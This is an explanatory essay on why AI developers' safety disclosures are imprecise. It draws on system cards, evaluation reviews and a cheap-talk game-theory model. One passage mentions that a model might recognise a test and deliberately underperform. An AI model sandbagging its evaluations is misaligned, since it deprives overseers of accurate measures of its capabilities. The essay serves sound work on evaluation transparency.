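# Why AI developers' safety disclosures are vague: the cheap-talk explanation and the reporting rules that could restore precision

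## Safety disclosures by AI developers and the ways they can be imprecise

A safety disclosure is a developer's public account of what its AI model can do, what harm could follow, and what the developer has done to prevent it. Developers usually make these disclosures in a system card, a report on capabilities, risks and safety tests published with a new model. (Some developers call it a model card or a model report.) Readers often cannot tell from the wording how dangerous a model is, or what test result would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The economic theory of "cheap talk" offers a possible explanation. When nobody can check a message, a sender whose interests differ from the reader's can credibly send only a rough one.

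Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, each published a long system card in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. The card's subjects range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to skill at office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven summary findings, and OpenAI revised or extended it on three later dates that month. Anthropic also regularly publishes a separate risk report, which covers all of its models together and discusses their safeguards in depth.

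In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, but the researchers still had difficulty comparing models because developers run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers can't have a novice actually make one, so they test parts of the task and stand-ins for it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and then rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Automated tests covered narrower skills. On a multiple-choice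 virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA suppliers' order screening. It met all five grading criteria for one virus out of ten. Anthropic said it increasingly doubts that this test shows anything about whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

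A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort that testers make, with prompts, tools and repeated attempts, to get a model's best performance. Refusals can interfere with it, because a model trained to decline questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers. For the tests where this was a problem, Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. Elicitation can also fall short through oversight. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its past evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Still, a score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do, and readers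 who know nothing about the elicitation can't tell how much more the model might be able to do.

### From test results to a verdict

Developers interpret their results using a safety framework, a standing policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability, or the test result, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, so everyone involved belongs to the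 company or its board.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is a public account of one such decision. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections,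 and it limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

A reader can follow most of the steps here, but this is harder with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes its thresholds in prose. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing among other things its weak original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

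It is unclear whether a rating of 3 from the biologists would have changed that. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies on reasoned arguments instead, which lets it adapt as the science changes but gives outsiders no fixed standard to hold it to. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next Claude model, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but still wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

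Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came near the Critical level. Anyone comparing verdicts over time has to check which version of the policy the developer applied.

### Who reads the reports, and what they decide

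Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, sort the readers of AI disclosures by the decisions they face. Investors decide where to put their capital, governments make and enforce policy, civil society groups decide what to press for, and researchers decide which safety problems to work on. The list could also include customers, who decide whether to buy a model and how much to entrust to it, and members of the public, who have little to decide except whether to trust the company. One text will not serve all these readers equally well. Allison-Hope and Wallace note that a benchmark score that helps a researcher or a customer is unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker.

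In financial reporting, information is "material" if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. By that standard, a vague phrase in a safety disclosure is harmless if every reader would act the same way on the exact figure. It is a problem if the phrase covers a range of figures, and a regulator would have asked for a delay at one end and allowed the model's release at the other.

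Regulators have recently become a more demanding audience. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has a compliance framework for the same two regimes. The companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

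All these readers depend on the developer, which knows more than they do and has a stake in what they decide. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations in its September card itself. A developer also earns money from releasing a model, and if it delays, it loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors.

### Four kinds of imprecision

Suppose a developer finds that its model correctly answers 71 percent of the questions in a virology test. A precise report would give that number and describe the test. The developer could also write a less informative report in at least four ways.

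A developer could send a *coarse* message, which names a wide category with clear edges, such as "The model scored in our middle band, which runs from 40 to 80 percent." The reader can be sure that the score is inside the band but cannot tell 41 from 79. Anthropic grades its DNA-screening test in bands like this. Its "low concern" level begins only when a model meets all five criteria for all ten viruses by at least one method, so a model that succeeds with nine viruses gets the same grade as one that succeeds with none. Anthropic published the underlying result (one of ten) next to the grade, so readers lost no information.

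A *vague* message, such as "The model showed moderate ability in virology", has unclear boundaries. One reader may take "moderate" to mean about half, another may think of a competent student, and the developer could later defend either reading. Verdicts on overall risk often use such words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses graded terms such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which are vague unless the writer ties them to numbers. In its September card, Anthropic moved its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", which gives the direction of the change but not its size. Many real statements are both coarse and vague. The CB-1 threshold covers a wide range of abilities, and the word "significantly" makes its lower boundary unclear. The same is true of OpenAI's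 condition about "many" hardened systems.

*Hedged* wording weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, as in "The model may be able to help a novice with some virology, and we cannot rule out more." The strength of Anthropic's claim about CB-1 varies within its September card. In the summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. Later it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and after the automated tests it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" it. The difference doesn't affect Anthropic's own decision, since it applies the CB-1 protections either way, but it matters to someone who wants to know how much harm the model could do if those protections failed.

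Hedges can also make a report more accurate. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Including the caution from the start would have helped readers who took the original results as proof of good behaviour.

The last kind is *silence*, as in "We tested the model's knowledge of virology before release." The sentence is true but omits the 71 percent. A developer could go further and not mention the test at all. Outsiders can ask about an omission only if they know something was left out. Anthropic, for instance, states in its policy that it redacts some sensitive details from its risk reports, such as those about training methods, so outsiders can at least ask about the redactions.

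### Why the kind of imprecision matters

Each kind of imprecision has its own likely causes, and a remedy for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, requiring developers to publish their scores would work quite well against coarse bands, whether a developer chose the band to blur a bad result or had no use for a finer scale because its safeguards were the same across the band. The requirement would do much less about vague verdicts, since many of them rest on experts' impressions rather than scores. Readers can check a phrase like "poor strategic judgment" only if the developer decides, before testing begins, which observations would count as good judgment.

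Lawyers add some hedges, but others reflect real doubt, so a ban on words like "may" would push honest developers to claim more confidence than they have. Better tests would reduce the doubt, and developers could also state probabilities that readers could later compare with events. A developer that stays silent may be hiding an embarrassing result, or it may be keeping instructions for making a weapon out of circulation. Forced publication would be wrong in the second case, but having an outside evaluator see the withheld material and report on it might work in both.

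Any such rule will also change how people read the reports, and so what developers gain from writing them in one way or another. Economists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other side does. If readers took every claim of "low risk" at face value, a developer with a moderately dangerous model would have a reason to write "low risk" as well. Readers would then learn to discount the phrase, and a developer whose model really was safe would lose a way of telling them so. Uninformative reports could persist like this even if both sides would be better off with informative ones, because neither side could gain by changing course alone.

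The imprecision of safety disclosures raises two questions. The first is whether the conflict of interest between developers and their readers explains it, or whether more ordinary causes, such as the difficulty of the measurements, account for most of it. The second is which reporting formats, outside checks and legal duties would make precise reporting the developer's best choice. The second answer depends a good deal on the first, because better tests would help a developer that does not know how dangerous its model is but would do little about one that knows and prefers not to say.

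## What evaluation reports leave out

By 2025 the leading developers were publishing a good deal about how they tested models for biological and chemical dangers. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) recorded which details the companies included and left out in three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting of each test against STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and others had proposed after the reports came out. Two of them judged most of the tests independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies and invited objections.

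For 16 of the 23 items on the STREAM checklist, at least one company had published some or all of the information, and for eight of those, at least one had published all of it. But no company came close to 16 items on any one test. OpenAI provided 11 of the 20 applicable items for a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

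Google published confidence intervals for its virology test but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores but no confidence intervals. Since a competitor had already published each of these items, secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

The missing expert scores also mattered because Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. (The comparison favors the model on the virology test, where the experts had taken a harder version.) Google's silence hid the comparison that would have worried readers most.

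None of the three companies provided the remaining seven items, which included an example question, full details of the elicitation, and the conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Publishing all 33 might have helped someone build a weapon, and later models might have learned the answers in training. Publishing a single question with the dangerous details blacked out would have carried much less risk. Withholding the conditions for abandoning a conclusion is harder to justify on security grounds, because it would not help anyone build a weapon to know, for example, that a score above 80 percent would have changed the developer's mind.

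The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about biology and chemistry to compare. However, this version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests, not "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or trials of how much a model helps people. A developer could therefore do badly on the checklist and still have published useful evidence of another kind.

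*From Claims to Compliance*, a paper by Mahule at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found similar problems in a larger sample from a different population. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Only 38.1 percent of the claims were well supported, and 20.1 percent had no support. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsupported. Few of these documents are likely to be system cards for frontier models, so the percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. But they suggest that unsupported claims are common even among people who have no expensive product to protect. If so, a conflict of interest with the reader can't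 be the only cause.

### Two models with the same score

A report can also mislead readers with an exact number. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which tests how well a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory work. In the version OpenAI used, the model had to pick a single correct answer from a list. o3 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 both scored 59 percent. A reader would conclude from those scores that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

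SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to identify all the correct answers on the list. When SecureBio ran this version, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent, about a quarter higher.

The easier version gives full marks to a model that recognises one right answer, even if it would have misjudged several of the others. Reed and colleagues suggest that this version may have reached saturation, the point at which a better model no longer gets a better score. The 59 and the 44 are not comparable, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. Comparing o1 with o3 in the same format is informative.

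OpenAI published the scores and named the format, so its wording was not vague or hedged. But the effect on readers was that of a coarse message, because the test itself did not distinguish between two models of different ability. OpenAI also did not explain how the format might affect the result.

There is little reason to suspect that the omission was deliberate. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test, ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. But the omission mattered, because OpenAI was telling readers at the time that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anyone trying to estimate how soon the models would reach that point needed to know whether their knowledge of virology was still growing. A rule requiring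 developers to publish exact scores would not have helped, because OpenAI had already published them.

### The missing step from score to verdict

Even a reader who fully understands a test may not know what score would be dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the same generation of reports that June and complained that the companies published scores without explaining why they implied safety. For example, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. It described one test as "reaching saturation" because the model did so well, and o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold. That may have been right, but OpenAI did not explain why a model could match experts on these tests and remain below the threshold, or what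 result would have put it above.

Google DeepMind explained its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro by writing that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making a weapon. This is vague enough to describe both a model that usually helps with most of the stages and one that hardly helps at all.

Anthropic set numerical thresholds for many of its biology tests, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. In its cybersecurity results, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 "achieved generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. This is particularly unhelpful because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so the wording could mean anything from a slight improvement to a perfect score. The number of networks Opus 4 passed would have been shorter and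 clearer.

Stein-Perlman was less critical of some verdicts than others. Google's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, even though Google did not give the threshold it used. One commenter on the post offered a reasonable defence of the biology verdicts, arguing that very demanding standards may be necessary because current tests don't require the long memory or continuous learning that real projects do. A model could therefore beat experts at answering questions and still be of limited use to someone running a weapons programme. But a developer who believes this should say so in writing, since it changes what the scores mean, and should also state what results would indicate danger.

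The post also gives examples of how much can depend on elicitation:

- Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks, and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had previously got 0.51 out of the older model.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, the figure rose to about 0.72.
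- Meta had reported weak results on some cybersecurity tests. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and on one set the score went from 5 percent to 100 percent.

Stein-Perlman acknowledged cherry-picking these cases, so they do not show the size of a typical error. Anthropic also cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even so, the gap between two testers' results for the same model was many times larger than the gap Anthropic found between two generations of models. If a report does not explain how testers elicited a model's capabilities, even a score given to two decimal places can be nearly useless as an estimate of what a determined user could achieve.

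### A survey in place of a test

As models improve, developers can run out of tests hard enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic had this problem when testing whether its models could automate research and development (R&D), which could speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work were already saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

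METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026, after Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions and some other unpublished material. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

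An employee who put the chance at 1 percent therefore had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. Sixteen such answers, even if honest, could not establish that the risk was very low. Anthropic made the message coarse when it designed the questionnaire, before anyone drafted the public report. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage.

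METR had other doubts about the survey. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. The wording may also have influenced the staff's answers, since the table containing the main question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them only after the follow-up, and one gave no direct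 answer.

Anthropic's sentence was clear but wrong, which makes it a different problem from coarse, vague or hedged statements, or from silence. METR's original review listed the miscount as a significant issue. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic had already disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, so it had not entirely hidden the disagreement.

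The reasoning from the survey to the verdict also had gaps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

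METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic seems to have reached the right verdict on weak evidence. This case doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that developers are vague because they have bad news to hide. As far as METR could tell, there was no bad news about Opus 4.6, and finer-grained survey answers would probably have strengthened Anthropic's case. Haste or poor survey design would explain the result at least as well.

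### System cards in autumn 2026

Some of the gaps from 2025 have since narrowed. Readers that year often had to guess which tests counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, sorts its biology tests into those that help assess the High threshold, those that help assess the Critical threshold, and those included only for information.

OpenAI also describes some of its tests in useful detail. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of whether a model can predict the outcome of biology experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. It gives the model a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then asks how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. A reader can tell from this description what skill the test measures and that 21 results are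 too few to support a confident conclusion.

#### OpenAI's cybersecurity verdict

OpenAI's recent judgments on cyberattacks come closest to a complete chain from test to verdict. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. This was a hedge, but OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of results. By 3 September it had dropped the hedge, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold.

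That verdict did not rest on a single score. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. A reader who saw only the ExploitGym score might have thought the model was middling. The working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system were much better evidence, because they resembled what the threshold describes.

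OpenAI reached the same verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra, and an outside test result is also available. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in none, according to a December 2026 report by EconoTimes. Readers can see fairly easily how this result bears on the threshold. The threshold still contains the vague word "many", but the vagueness matters less when a model is well past the boundary.

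#### The biology verdicts

OpenAI's language on biology has also become firmer. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards as a precaution but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In November 2026, it said outright that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold.

The open question is now how far the model is from Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted a small improvement on the tests for that level and doubted, without much confidence, that the model had reached it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in the model's biological abilities. It also states that the testers got access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Under STREAM, developers should disclose how long they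 had to interpret their results. Dates like these let readers judge whether a serious problem could still have delayed a release.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, combines precise evidence with an imprecise conclusion. Anthropic judged that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce weapons specialists. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific projects, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage project, 13 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle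 yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, but the plans remained impractical. It is sensible to give feasibility more weight, since saving time on a plan matters little if the plan doesn't work. But it is unclear whether a score of 5 out of 10, or a saving of 30 working days, would have been enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but thought that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. He was not convinced that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

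MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's similar verdict on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to gather better evidence by developing new CB-2 tests with third parties, running more trials with people and conducting independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May.

When Anthropic changes a verdict, it may explain why only afterwards. In September, it attributed its higher estimate of misalignment risk to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That explanation is useful, but it did not help anyone predict the change or check whether an earlier incident should already have caused it.

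Some of the contrast between the cyber and biology verdicts probably comes from differences in what can be tested rather than in candour. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed. One working attack on a browser is informative even if the model failed many times before. To show that a model lacks an ability, the developer has to argue from its failures, and better elicitation might turn those into successes. Biology is harder still because nobody can responsibly carry the test through to a finished weapon. These difficulties make a vague "not yet" easier to excuse, but they don't explain why a developer could not name, before testing, at least one result that would change its mind.

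#### Google's report on Gemini 4

Google's October 2026 safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, is far more extensive than the six multiple-choice results that Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a dozen pages cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They discuss how an attack might happen, outside testing, and the possibility that the model recognised a test and deliberately underperformed. Google also describes its elicitation separately and assesses the model against its "critical capability levels", the thresholds in its own safety framework.

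One of its main findings on automated research is that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". How informative this is depends on what counts as significant. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. With METR's figure, the two sides could at least argue about whether a near-doubling is dangerous rather than about what "significant" means.

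## The cheap-talk model and its bias parameter

A developer that knows exactly how dangerous its AI model is, and can express this as one number, might still be unable to inform a regulator, because the regulator would have no reason to believe the number. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can get through in a situation like this. Their paper is the starting point for the economics of cheap talk, in which messages are free to send, cannot be checked and bind nobody, and lying carries no penalty.

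### The game

The developer knows its model's danger level, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The reader knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The developer sends a message, and the reader then chooses a level of restriction, *a*, from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (a complete ban). A fully informed reader would set *a* equal to θ, so a danger level of 0.6 would lead to restrictions of 0.6.

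Real danger has many dimensions, but a fall 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare suggests thinking of θ as the decision the reader would make if it knew everything the sender knows.

The reader wants to make (*a* − θ)² as small as possible. Because the error is squared, restrictions that are too heavy are as bad as ones that are too light by the same amount, and an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The developer wants somewhat lighter restrictions, so it tries to minimise (*a* − (θ − *b*))², where *b* is its bias, known to both sides. With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose model has a danger level of 0.6 would like restrictions of 0.55.

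The conflict of interest here is fairly mild. Both sides agree that a more dangerous model needs heavier restrictions, perhaps because a catastrophe would ruin the developer too. They disagree only about how heavy the restrictions should be. If the developer wanted the lightest possible restrictions whatever the danger, it would always send the most reassuring message and the reader would ignore it. The MIT lecturer compares this case to an employer asking job applicants whether they are good workers.

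### Why the reader can't believe an exact figure

If developers always reported θ truthfully and the reader always believed them, a developer with a danger level of 0.6 would get restrictions of 0.6. But it wants restrictions of 0.55, and it could get them by reporting 0.55 instead. Every developer has the same incentive to underreport, though those near the bottom of the scale have less room to do so.

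If the reader added 0.05 to every report, the developer would subtract 0.10, the reader would then add 0.10, and so on. No correction solves the problem, because the developer can anticipate any correction the reader applies mechanically. As long as reports are precise enough for the reader to work out θ, a developer can gain by imitating one whose model is slightly less dangerous.

### How rough categories can be credible

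Small lies are the problem, so a reporting language that makes them impossible can help. Suppose the developer can only call its model "low", "medium" or "high" risk. A developer that wants to understate the risk by 0.05 has to move down a whole category, which may lower the restrictions by far more than it wants.

This works only if the categories are the right size. If each covered a third of the scale, the reader would answer "low" with restrictions of 0.167, the middle of the bottom third, and "medium" with 0.5. A developer at 0.35 wants 0.30, which is closer to 0.167 than to 0.5, so it would say "low" even though its model belongs in the medium range. The reader would realise this and take "low" to cover more of the scale. The boundary has to move up until no developer near it prefers to report the wrong category.

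To find the boundaries, suppose there are *N* messages, and message *i* means that the danger level lies between t(i−1) and t(i), with t(0) = 0 and t(N) = 1. All values within a range are equally likely, so the reader's best response is the midpoint, (t(i−1) + t(i))/2.

A developer exactly on the boundary t(i) must be indifferent between the message for the range below and the message for the range above. If it preferred the lower message, developers slightly above the boundary would prefer it too, and the message would no longer mean what the reader thought. Being indifferent means that the developer's ideal restrictions, t(i) − b, are halfway between the reader's two responses:

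t(i) − b = ½ × [(t(i−1) + t(i))/2 + (t(i) + t(i+1))/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives the rule for the boundaries:

t(i+1) = 2t(i) − t(i−1) − 4b

Subtracting t(i) from both sides shows that each range is shorter than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three ranges of lengths L, L − 0.2 and L − 0.4 must add up to 1, so L is 0.533.

| Message | Danger levels covered | Reader's response |
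|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Medium | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

The developer at 0.6, which wants restrictions of 0.55, now tells the truth because "medium" leads to restrictions of 0.70, which is 0.15 too high, while "low" would lead to 0.267, which is 0.283 too low. It would prefer a level in between, but no message will produce one.

The most reassuring message, "low", covers more than half the scale, while "high" covers less than a seventh. A developer that says "high" is admitting something against its interest, so the reader can take it fairly literally. Developers are tempted to say "low", and that message is credible only because it is so broad that the reader learns little from it.

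OpenAI stated its conclusion about Astra's cyberattack abilities more precisely than Anthropic stated its conclusion about Mythos 5.1's abilities in biology. This difference fits the pattern, but it could also arise because it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability.

### How bias limits the number of messages

Four messages are impossible with a bias of 0.05. Their ranges would have lengths of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, and a length cannot be negative.

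Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, solves the boundary rule for any number of messages. In the notation used here, the solution is

t(i) = i/N + 2bi(N − i)

The first term divides the scale equally, and the second pushes each boundary up to offset the bias. The top range then has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This has to be positive, so *N* messages are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

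Two messages are therefore possible only if the bias is below 0.25, three only if it is below 0.083, and four only if it is below 0.042. The following table shows the most informative outcome at several levels of bias.

| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Range of the most reassuring message | Reader's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.016 |
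| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.700 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.900 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

Precision falls quickly even when interests are quite close. If a developer wants restrictions only one-hundredth of the scale lighter than the reader does (a bias of 0.01), it can use at most seven categories. At a bias of 0.20, the reader can learn only whether the model is in the most dangerous tenth, and at 0.25 or above the reader learns nothing.

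The exact numbers depend on assuming that all danger levels are equally likely and that losses are squared. Crawford and Sobel proved the general pattern, a scale divided into ranges, under broader assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirms the theorem and gives a new proof.

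### Babbling

A bias small enough to allow three messages does not guarantee that anyone will use them. The reader could ignore whatever the developer writes and always choose restrictions of 0.5, the best guess without information. The developer would then have no reason to choose its words carefully, and the reader would be right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists at every level of bias, even zero.

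With a bias of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with two messages, divided at 0.6. The reader's expected squared error is 0.083 with babbling, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. Full disclosure would reduce it to zero but is not an equilibrium. The typical error is about 0.29 with babbling and 0.13 with three messages, so even rough categories help the reader considerably.

The basic game doesn't settle which of these outcomes will occur, and it doesn't rule out babbling. Economists often assume the most informative outcome will occur, since Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further conditions, both sides prefer it before the sender learns the facts. Some later work supports this assumption. For example, when a few senders are always honest and a few receivers believe everything, one version of the game ends up close to the most informative outcome.

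This makes it hard to test the theory by looking at how vague reports are. A bias of 0.05 is consistent with one, two or three categories, so an uninformative report does not prove that the bias is large. A report that credibly distinguished ten levels of danger would be better evidence about the bias, because without checks or penalties it would require a bias below about 0.006.

### An uninformed reader is not a fooled reader

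A reader who understands the game isn't deceived. When the developer says "low", the reader knows the danger level could be anywhere from 0 to 0.533 and chooses restrictions of 0.267. These are too strict for a model at 0.05 and too lenient for one at 0.50, but the errors average out to zero.

A developer with a very safe model therefore faces more restrictions than it would if the reader knew how safe the model was. At a danger level of 0.05, the developer wants no restrictions, and an informed reader would impose only 0.05. It gets 0.267 because it can't credibly distinguish itself from a developer at 0.50. At the other end of the range, the public is underprotected, because a model that needs restrictions of 0.50 gets only about half that.

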